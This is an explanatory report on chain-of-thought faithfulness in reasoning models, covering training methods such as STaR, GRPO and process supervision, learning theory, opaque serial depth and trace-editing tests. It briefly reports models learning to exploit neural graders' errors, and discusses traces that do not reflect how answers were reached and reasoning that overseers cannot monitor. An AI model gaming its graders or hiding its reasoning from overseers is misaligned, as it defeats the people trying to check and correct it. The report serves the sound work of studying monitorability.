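# Chain-of-thought faithfulness and why training a model's reasoning steps may not improve its answers

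## How reasoning models are trained to write steps and answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Researchers call the text of those steps a chain of thought, or a trace. Developers train models to write traces because models that write steps first tend to get more answers right on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. People also read traces to find out why a model went wrong or to look for behaviour that its operators would not allow. Better steps sometimes bring better answers, but many studies have found that one can improve without the other. The question throughout this report is whether training that improves the trace also improves the answer.

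### One problem, its trace and its answer

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? A model might write:

> 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.

The two sums are the trace. The 9 at the end is the final answer, the part a grader marks right or wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this problem to introduce the idea. In the paper's illustration, the model gives 27 when it answers immediately and 9 when it writes the steps.

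A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text so far is "23 − 20 =", the model might give "3" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over other numerals. The 3 then becomes part of the input for every later token, so at "3 + 6 =" the model has only one calculation left. A model that must answer straight after the question has to do both calculations in a single run.

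A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that written steps can get around this limit. Each token can record part of the work for the model to use when producing later tokens, and the model can write more tokens for a harder problem.

A model can draw on earlier tokens when it generates later ones, but it does not have to. The question stays in the input throughout, so a model that can get the answer from the question alone may do so regardless of what the trace contains. The trace also does not have to make sense to a person for the model to use it.

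### From prompting to training

In 2022, users got models to write reasoning traces mainly through prompting, without changing the models themselves. Wei and colleagues put eight example problems, solved step by step, before each new question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Further experiments tested which part of the technique raised accuracy. With a smaller model, LaMDA 137B, the worked steps raised accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it scored 6.4%, and when it wrote the steps after the answer, it scored 6.1%. So extra tokens alone did not help that model, and neither did steps written too late to influence the answer.

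The simplest way to train a model on traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. At each position, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the example's next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.9. In standard SFT, every token counts equally. The apple trace has about a dozen tokens and the final answer has one, so most of what the model learns from this example is how to write the trace.

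Example traces can come from people paid to write derivations, logs from search algorithms, or language models (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Traces from language models usually need a filter, which can check every step or only the final answer.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) filters reasoning traces by their final answer. It has a model write traces and answers for a large set of questions, keeps the outputs that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. The method does not check the steps, and it assumes that traces that reach right answers are better than those that don't.

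When the model gets a question wrong, STaR adds a second procedure called rationalisation. The model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a trace that leads to it. The model then trains on the trace with the hint removed, as if it had written the trace unaided.

On addition of numbers up to five digits long, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds of the loop, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on answers without reasoning steps. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR scored 12.5 percentage points higher than a model fine-tuned to predict answers directly.

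In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of learning from example outputs. A scoring program gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR approximates this, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR leaves wrong outputs out of the training data, while many reinforcement learning methods train the model to make them less probable.

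DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning to traces at a much larger scale in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the recipe. They started from a pretrained model and skipped SFT. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

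- An accuracy reward. In mathematics this was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not; for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases.
- A format reward for putting the trace inside its tags.

The reward did not depend on the content of the trace. The team also avoided using neural networks to grade answers or steps, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders' errors. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 outputs per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became more common.

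DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, combined the two kinds of training. Its developers fine-tuned on a few thousand traces edited for readability, ran reinforcement learning, and then collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of supervised fine-tuning. As in STaR, they kept only outputs with correct answers, but they also threw out traces that were hard to read.

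### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguished outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, from process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps. Much of the later debate rests on this distinction. Uesato and colleagues count SFT on written traces as process supervision, because the steps themselves are the target. R1-Zero's accuracy reward is clearly outcome supervision. In reinforcement learning, process supervision usually needs a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

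A small calculation shows how differently the two can act on the same outputs. R1-Zero's training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper replacement for an older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO typically trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished output will go on to earn. GRPO does without that network. It samples several outputs to the same question and compares their rewards. Each output gets an "advantage":

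advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four outputs to the apple problem. The last two columns give the advantages under each kind of supervision.

| Output | Trace | Final answer | Reward | Outcome advantage, all tokens | Process advantage, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 | +2.31, then +1.15 |
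| 2 | 23 − 20 = 4; 4 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 | −1.73, then −0.87 |
| 3 | 23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 | +0.29, then −0.87 |
| 4 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 26 | 0 | −1 | −0.87 |

Under outcome supervision, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong answers get −1. A format reward that all four outputs earned would not change these advantages, because it would raise the average by the same amount. Every token in an output, in both the trace and the answer, receives that output's advantage. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

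Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. The first stops rewarding further changes to a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a token's probability from 0.50 to above 0.60 earns no extra reward. The second penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy.

After "23 − 20 =", output 1 continues with 3, which raises the probability of 3. Output 3 also continues with 3, but because its final answer was wrong, it lowers that probability by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. Output 2 continues with 4, which raises the probability of 4, and no other output lowers it. Overall, this group makes a subtraction error more likely.

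Over many groups this should correct itself, because a trace that contains the 4 will usually go on to 10 and lose its reward. But the correction works only through the final answer. If a faulty step leads to the right answer as often as a sound one does, outcome supervision does not favor the sound one.

For process supervision, suppose a PRM scores each correct step 1 and each incorrect step 0. Three of the seven steps in the table are correct. Output 4's sum is arithmetically correct, but it adds apples that the cafeteria has already used, so it scores 0. In the *DeepSeekMath* version of process supervision, training subtracts the average of all seven scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, which turns each 1 into +1.15 and each 0 into −0.87. A token's advantage is the sum of these values from its own step to the end of the output. After "23 − 20 =", training now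 pushes the probability of the 3 up in both outputs that contain it, and pushes the probability of the 4 down. The same four outputs therefore train the model to subtract correctly, provided that the PRM has scored the steps correctly.

GRPO with outcome supervision provides no training signal about correctness when the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, because their rewards are the same. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

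### Four properties of a trace and its answer

People who speak of "good reasoning" in a model can mean several things. The apple problem is enough to pull them apart.

The first is that the final answer is correct. Here that means 9, and a program can check it.

A trace is valid if its steps are a correct derivation for the problem posed, whatever the network did internally. Output 1 has a valid trace. Output 2 has an invalid one because it contains two errors, which happen to cancel and give the right answer. This happens in practice, though it can be rare. When Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA outputs with correct answers, they found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues specifically counted such cases because they are much harder to spot than traces that end in a wrong answer, which are easy to discard. A model could also produce a valid trace but a wrong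 answer, for example by writing both sums correctly and then giving 8 as its final answer.

A trace is useful if writing it makes the model more likely to answer correctly, so usefulness depends on the model as well as the text. If a model gets 9 only 40% of the time when it answers at once and 95% of the time after writing the two sums, the trace is useful. For a model that always answers 9, the same trace is equally valid but not useful. A trace can also be useful without being valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on traces with scrambled opening sentences. With light scrambling, the models answered about as accurately as models trained on clean traces, although none of their traces was a valid derivation.

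Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If the apple problem came with a note giving the teacher's answer as 9, a model might take the 9 from the note and still write the two sums. The answer would be correct and the trace valid, but the trace would not be faithful, because the model did not use the sums to get the answer. STaR's rationalisation creates similar training examples, because the model has the answer before it writes the steps. A faithful trace can also be wrong. If a model miscalculates 23 − 20 as 4, adds 6 and answers 10, a trace showing those steps is faithful.

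Researchers have to test whether a trace is faithful, because they can't tell from reading it alone. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian research institute, describes two common tests. In one, researchers plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it. In the other, they edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. Kambhampati and colleagues object to the phrase "reasoning trace" because, they say, it encourages readers to assume faithfulness before anyone has tested for it. Here, "trace" does not imply faithfulness.

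SFT on clean traces and process supervision both encourage validity, which a supervisor can check. Outcome supervision favours steps that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not they are valid. None of the three measures faithfulness. Whether a better trace brings a better answer therefore depends a good deal on whether more valid steps are also more useful, which is not guaranteed.

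Making a trace easier to read may not make the answer more accurate. R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the developers of DeepSeek-R1 added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the traces in one language and made them easier to read, while accuracy held steady in mathematics and fell slightly in coding.

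## Theory: when a better trace should produce a better answer

### The trace term and the answer term

Let x be a question, z a trace and a the final answer. The chance that a reasoning model gives that answer is

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. The trace term, p(z | x), is the chance of writing a particular trace. The answer term, p(a | x, z), is the chance of giving answer a after that trace. The formula is an identity of probability, so it holds whether or not the traces are valid or faithful.

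Training on traces is meant to change which traces the model writes, while training on answers is meant to change how it answers after a given trace. A better mix of traces raises accuracy only if the model answers correctly more often after the traces that training adds than after the ones it removes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training raises the share of valid traces from 60% to 90%. The benefit depends on how the model does after an invalid trace:

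| Accuracy after a valid trace | Accuracy after an invalid trace | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 89.5% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 30% | 66% | 84% | 18 points |

In each row, the gain is the 30-point rise in the share of valid traces multiplied by the gap in answer accuracy between valid and invalid traces. That gap can be small because the model gets the answer from the question alone, or because invalid traces still help it answer correctly, as the scrambled traces of Puduppully and colleagues seem to have done.

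The calculation assumes that the gap is causal. Models tend to write valid traces on easy problems, and they also tend to get easy problems right, so a gap can appear even when the trace has no effect on the answer. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems the model writes a valid trace 90% of the time and answers correctly 95% of the time, whatever the trace. On hard problems it writes a valid trace 30% of the time and answers correctly 45% of the time, again whatever the trace. Valid traces again make up 60% of the total. Accuracy is 82.5% after a valid trace and about 51% after an invalid one, so the formula predicts a gain of about 9 points from raising the share of valid traces to 90%, but the true gain is zero because the trace doesn't affect the answer. To measure the causal gap, a researcher has to change the trace while holding the question fixed. The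 resulting change in the final answer measures its dependence on the trace.

The calculation also assumes that training doesn't change the answer term. If accuracy after a valid trace falls from 90% to 80% during training, the 18-point gain shrinks to 9 points, and the 1.5-point gain becomes a loss of 7.5 points.

### Where the gradient comes from

Training follows a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to improve the training objective. Four common training signals affect the two terms differently.

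Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces trains the model to predict each token of an example trace, which raises the trace's probability given the question, p(z | x). The loss doesn't depend on the answer, so the model can keep lowering it by learning phrasing and layout that don't affect the answer.

In SFT on answer tokens, the example's trace is part of the input, and the gradient raises p(a | x, z). A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes each answer token partly from internal states at earlier positions, including those of the trace. The gradient reaches these states, so it changes how the model processes a trace, but it does not directly make any trace token more probable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Each run of the model ends by picking a token, and no gradient passes back through that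 choice to the previous run. If the question alone reveals the answer, the model can also lower the loss on the answer tokens without using the trace.

A reward on the trace makes high-scoring traces more probable. Every answer that might follow a given trace earns the same reward, so the updates to the probabilities of different answers cancel out on average. The reward therefore directly changes only the probabilities of traces, not the probabilities of answers given a trace.

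A reward on the answer acts on both terms, because it reinforces the trace tokens before a correct answer along with the answer itself, as in the GRPO example. The size of the push on a trace depends on how far the model's accuracy after that trace is from its average accuracy. In the illustration where invalid traces lead to 85% accuracy, average accuracy is 88%, so a valid trace earns on average 0.02 more than the mean reward and an invalid one 0.03 less. Where invalid traces lead to 30% accuracy, the figures are 0.24 more and 0.36 less. An outcome reward therefore pushes the model towards valid traces twelve times as hard in the second setting, before any division by the standard deviation. The push grows with the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid traces, which also determines whether better traces improve answers.

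The formula separates two probabilities, but the model uses the same weights to produce traces and final answers. A model that learns from example traces that 23 − 20 is 3 may also become better at answering that question directly. Training on thousands of traces in an unfamiliar format could instead disrupt how the model gets from its last step to its answer. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger, which is one reason researchers run experiments that compute the loss on answer tokens alone.

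### Learning from whole traces or from answers alone

Learning theorists have worked out how many examples a learner needs with and without the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies an unknown rule that reads a string of bits and produces the next bit. Applying the rule T times produces a trace, whose last bit is the answer. The learner has to predict the answer for new inputs after training on examples that show either the whole trace or only the answer.

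The number of examples the learner needs does not grow with T if it sees whole traces. If it sees only answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules the learner has to consider. Both results require this set to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

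Language models pick tokens at random, so a trace contains only one sample from the probabilities at each step. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to this case. In one example, a rule computes the probability of the next bit from the last d bits. For traces of d² steps, a learner needs on the order of d examples if it sees the traces and d² if it sees only the answers. When d is 100, that is roughly a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules from traces, but none can learn them from answers alone if it is hard to learn a parity function from noisy examples, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

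These are good theoretical grounds for training on traces, but the set-up assumes a link between the steps and the answer that is in doubt for language models. The same rule produces the example traces and the answers, so each trace is valid and faithful by construction, and a learner that has mastered the steps has also mastered the answer. Traces written by a person or another language model are not guaranteed to be valid or faithful. Doron-Arad and colleagues also describe rules whose steps are arbitrarily hard to learn although the last bit is always 0, so studying the steps would be wasted effort.

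In this theory, traces can never hurt because the learner can ignore them. Standard SFT doesn't allow this, because its loss includes every trace token.

### How much harder outcome feedback is to learn from

A similar question about rewards arises in reinforcement learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot make new ones. Each attempt has H steps. With process supervision, the learner sees the reward for every step, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total.

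Totals look much harder to learn from. Suppose each recorded attempt has ten steps with two options at each step, chosen by coin flip. Any particular sequence of ten choices turns up about once in 1,024 attempts, so the data contain very few examples of the sequence that a better policy would follow. (A policy is a rule for choosing the next step.) But any particular choice at a particular step turns up in half the attempts. Jia and colleagues prove that this weaker kind of coverage is enough. Their learner fits a model of the step rewards so that the sums match the recorded totals, fills in the missing step rewards from that model, and then runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

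H^1.5 × √(C / n)

where n is the number of attempts. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the recorded one make a given choice in a given state. So outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in H. In the simplest version of the result, the data must cover every policy that the learner might end up with, which is a demanding condition.

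The coverage requirement is even harder to meet for a language model, where the state is all the text so far. The last state then contains the whole trace, so covering every state means covering every trace. Process supervision has the same problem, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but both guarantees may be too weak to be much use in practice.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, to get within ε of the best policy on a problem with H steps, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts with outcome labels, against H³/ε² with step rewards. For a 20-step problem, that is about 20 times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound uses a very simple environment, with one state at each stage, two actions and no randomness in what follows an action, so the extra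 data is needed entirely because the outcome label combines H rewards into one number.

Learning can take far more attempts if the outcome is not a sum. Ren and Xie also analyse tasks where an attempt earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and show that any offline learner may need a number of attempts that doubles with each added step. For 20 steps, their bound implies more than 262,000 attempts to get the expected shortfall below one eighth. These tasks look like a long derivation in which one mistake ruins the answer. However, the hard case assumes data with almost no successes, whereas a pretrained model often solves a fair share of its training problems from the start.

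The pattern is similar in online learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, as in GRPO. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if some fixed distribution of data would cover all the policies being considered. They also construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. Learning it from outcome feedback requires exponentially many samples in d, while about d² are enough with step rewards.

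*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a University of Hong Kong thesis, considers a different task, learning a verifier, which is a program that judges whether a chain of n steps reaches the right answer. It claims that learning from final labels takes about n/log n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The claim applies where two models can give the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8, compared with a predicted 5.4 for chains of average length.

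The theorem's two error bounds are not enough to support the proof. Both grow in proportion to n and differ only in a logarithm, so dividing one by the other does not give n/log n. Guo also acknowledges that the bounds are vacuous at practical training sizes. The measured ratio is better evidence than the theorem, though it comes from one kind of problem.

These results are consistent with one another. Jia and colleagues claim equivalence only up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, which allows for an extra factor of H and for n/log n. The exponential barrier for all-or-nothing tasks arises because the outcome is not a sum of step rewards. Assigning the whole reward to the last step would restore the sum, but the last state would then have to record all the earlier steps, and coverage would become exponentially hard instead. Guo's learner produces a verifier, whereas the others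 produce a policy.

The policy-learning results share an assumption that matters more than their exponents for whether better traces produce better answers. They assume that the step rewards are the components of the outcome, so a policy that earns more step reward does better by definition. A PRM that scores validity doesn't meet this assumption. If the final answer barely depends on whether the steps are valid, a model can earn more step reward without becoming more accurate, regardless of the amount of data.

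### When an outcome reward improves the trace

The results on data requirements concern the best possible algorithm, which may be very different from the ones developers use. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, on a very small transformer. The input lists the links of two chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point on the starting point's chain. If the chain runs 7, 2, 9, 4 and the model starts at 7, the answer is 4 and the natural trace is 2, 9, 4.

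The reward depends only on the answer, so it does not single out the direct, step-by-step trace. A model that mostly steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards and almost never jumps to the other chain will also eventually reach the right end, though its trace can be any length. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nonetheless leads the model to the direct trace, provided that enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The model can then solve longer problems too. If such easy problems become vanishingly rare, the model's outputs stay almost unchanged even after exponentially long training. The proof covers a single-layer model with simplified attention, though they found the same pattern when training larger language models on mathematics.

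*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a related method for models that judge other models' solutions. The judge model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes its own trace, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that last prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the step labels do not affect it.

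The theory behind TIPS uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the true validity of its steps, Z the judge's trace, and R the judge's internal state after reading the solution but before writing anything. The first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the trace carries about the outcome:

I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P)

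H(D | R) is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it writes, and H_b(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P, the judge's final error rate. If the judge starts out uncertain and ends up accurate, the information must have come through the trace. The second theorem turns this into a minimum for information about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ I(Z; D | R) − H(D | Y, R)

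The subtracted quantity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the judge were told which steps were valid. This uncertainty is usually small in mathematics, because a solution whose steps are all valid has a correct answer.

Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge can tell nothing before writing, so that its initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If its final error rate is 10%, the trace carries at least 0.53 bits about the outcome. If knowing the valid steps would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the trace carries at least 0.43 bits about the steps. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to see how the guarantee can fail:

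- **Shortcuts.** If the judge could already predict the outcome with 90% accuracy before writing, its initial uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits and the minimum would fall below zero.
- **Poor learning.** If training does not bring the error rate down, the trace need not contain anything.
- **Loose links between steps and outcome.** If knowing the valid steps would still leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty, the minimum drops to 0.03 bits.
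- **A weak starting model.** The trace may have to contain the information, but the model may be unable to express it as sound step-by-step checking.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Fan and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution. The version built for long reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, and a version without long reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. When the team had the version without long reasoning give its labels without writing a trace first, training improved its step checking by only 0.7 points.

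On agent tasks, such as using software tools over several turns, accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent may fail because of an action it never took, so the outcome is less closely tied to the visible steps. The clearest failure involved an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which quickly became better at predicting whether solutions were correct, while its step checking peaked early and then got worse. A version that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both. The team suspects the original model had found a shortcut for predicting the outcome.

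TIPS is evidence that training on answers can improve traces, which is the reverse of the usual hope. However, the theorems guarantee only that the trace contains information about the steps, not that a person could read it.

### How much a model can compute without a trace

A trace matters most when the model could not have reached the answer without one. The chain task is an example. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture about circuits, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve it in a single step for chains of every length. The proof does not show how much a particular model can do before it writes anything.

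Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much serial computation a network can do between points that a person can interpret, such as tokens of the trace. They break the network's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two interpretable points in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding eight numbers, for instance, takes three rounds, because a computer can add pairs at the same time.

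Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, so the Google DeepMind team calculated upper limits on its depth. For the Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 operations for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Longer inputs add little depth. Even at the largest model's maximum input length, only 340 of the 11,662 operations depend on the length of the text.

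Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under a slightly different count:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and S the length of the text. A 60-layer model of width 8,192 that reads 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, but doubling the text adds only 60. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly made computations longer by letting models write more.

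If a problem needs a longer chain of operations than the model's depth allows, the answer term in the two-factor formula must differ greatly between traces that contain the necessary work and traces that don't. The difference need not be large for problems below that limit, and the limit is high. Several thousand elementary operations don't amount to several thousand reasoning steps, but they may well be enough for the two sums in the apple problem. Training can also change how much of the available depth a model uses. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains models to combine several written steps into a single run. The model's depth stays the same, but its answer may no longer depend on steps it used to need.

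Depth does not measure whether the trace is valid or even legible. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material and nobody has since added new kinds of token or changed how the model reads them. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change whether a token counts, even if it leaves the traces garbled. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate depth before training begins, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell from the trace what a model is doing.

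The choice of what counts as interpretable can greatly change the result. DiffusionGemma is a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 if the intermediate drafts are not interpretable, and 23,571 if they are. The corresponding Gemma 4 model has a depth of 21,235, so the higher figure is about 29 times as large.

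Other designs let a model reason across steps without passing its reasoning through written text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a token, so its opaque depth grows with every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if a memory stored internal states between queries, the size of the network would no longer limit this depth. A model of either kind could solve long problems while its visible trace contributed little to the answer.

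It is hard to tell from outside whether any leading commercial model has moved in this direction. After questions about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. They think greater depth may contribute, but the cause is unclear.

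## Tests of whether a finished model's answer depends on its trace

A network's opaque serial depth limits what it could work out before writing anything, but only an experiment can show whether a model's answers depend on what it writes. Researchers check this with the two common faithfulness tests, editing the trace and planting a hint, but these tests measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same trace.

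### Editing the trace

A trace-editing test starts from an ordinary output. The researcher keeps the question, changes the trace, puts the changed trace back into the model's input as though the model had written it, and asks for the final answer. For the apple problem, whose trace is "23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 9", the four common edits look like this:

- Cut the trace short. The model sees only "23 − 20 = 3" and has to answer at once.
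- Insert a mistake. The first step becomes "23 − 20 = 4" and the model writes the rest. If it follows its own steps, it will answer 10.
- Paraphrase the trace. "Twenty of the 23 apples are gone, leaving three" has the same content in other words. If accuracy drops, the original wording may have carried information that a reader cannot see.
- Replace the trace with filler, such as a row of dots. If the dots raise accuracy above what the model gets with no trace at all, it is using the extra tokens for computation that never appears in the text.

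In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran all four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks and 100 traces per question. In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

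Other questions gave very different results. The two middle columns below show the approximate chance that an edit changed the answer, averaged over all the places in the trace where the researchers could make it.

| Test | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
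| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Answers depended on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA, yet writing the trace raised the model's accuracy by only one percentage point. The steps must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, and on HellaSwag they did more harm than good. So answers must depend on the trace for better traces to improve them, as the two-factor formula implies, but dependence is not enough. Editing a trace can show that it affects the answer, but not that it makes the answer more accurate.

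The filler dots never raised accuracy, which matches Wei and colleagues' finding for LaMDA. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, so the wording of this model's traces probably did not contain hidden useful information. Both results come from a model that predates large-scale reinforcement learning on traces and may not hold for its successors.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the model wrote no trace. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models again depended less on the trace, and models of every size depended on it more when there were more numbers to add. This is probably because a model relies on its steps when it can't get the answer without them.

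### When the model can do without its steps

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *The Reliance Hypothesis* by changing the language of the question. They gave four open-weight models the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. The models under test and the one that made the edits ranged from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Of the languages tested, English has the most text available for training and Yoruba the least, a difference of nearly eight orders of magnitude. One edit replaced a single word of the trace with its opposite. On questions that call for knowledge, such as clinical medicine, this changed 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Mathematics and logic questions showed no such trend. A model may remember a medical fact in English but have to piece it together in Yoruba, whereas it has to work through a calculation in any language.

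Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the Yoruba figure describes a selected minority. But the pattern holds in a fairer comparison, limited to questions that a model answered validly in both languages. For knowledge questions, the one-word edit changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

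Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 recent models by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counting how often the answer changed, a rate they call step necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and counted how often it recovered the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, step necessity was 91% to 93% for two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

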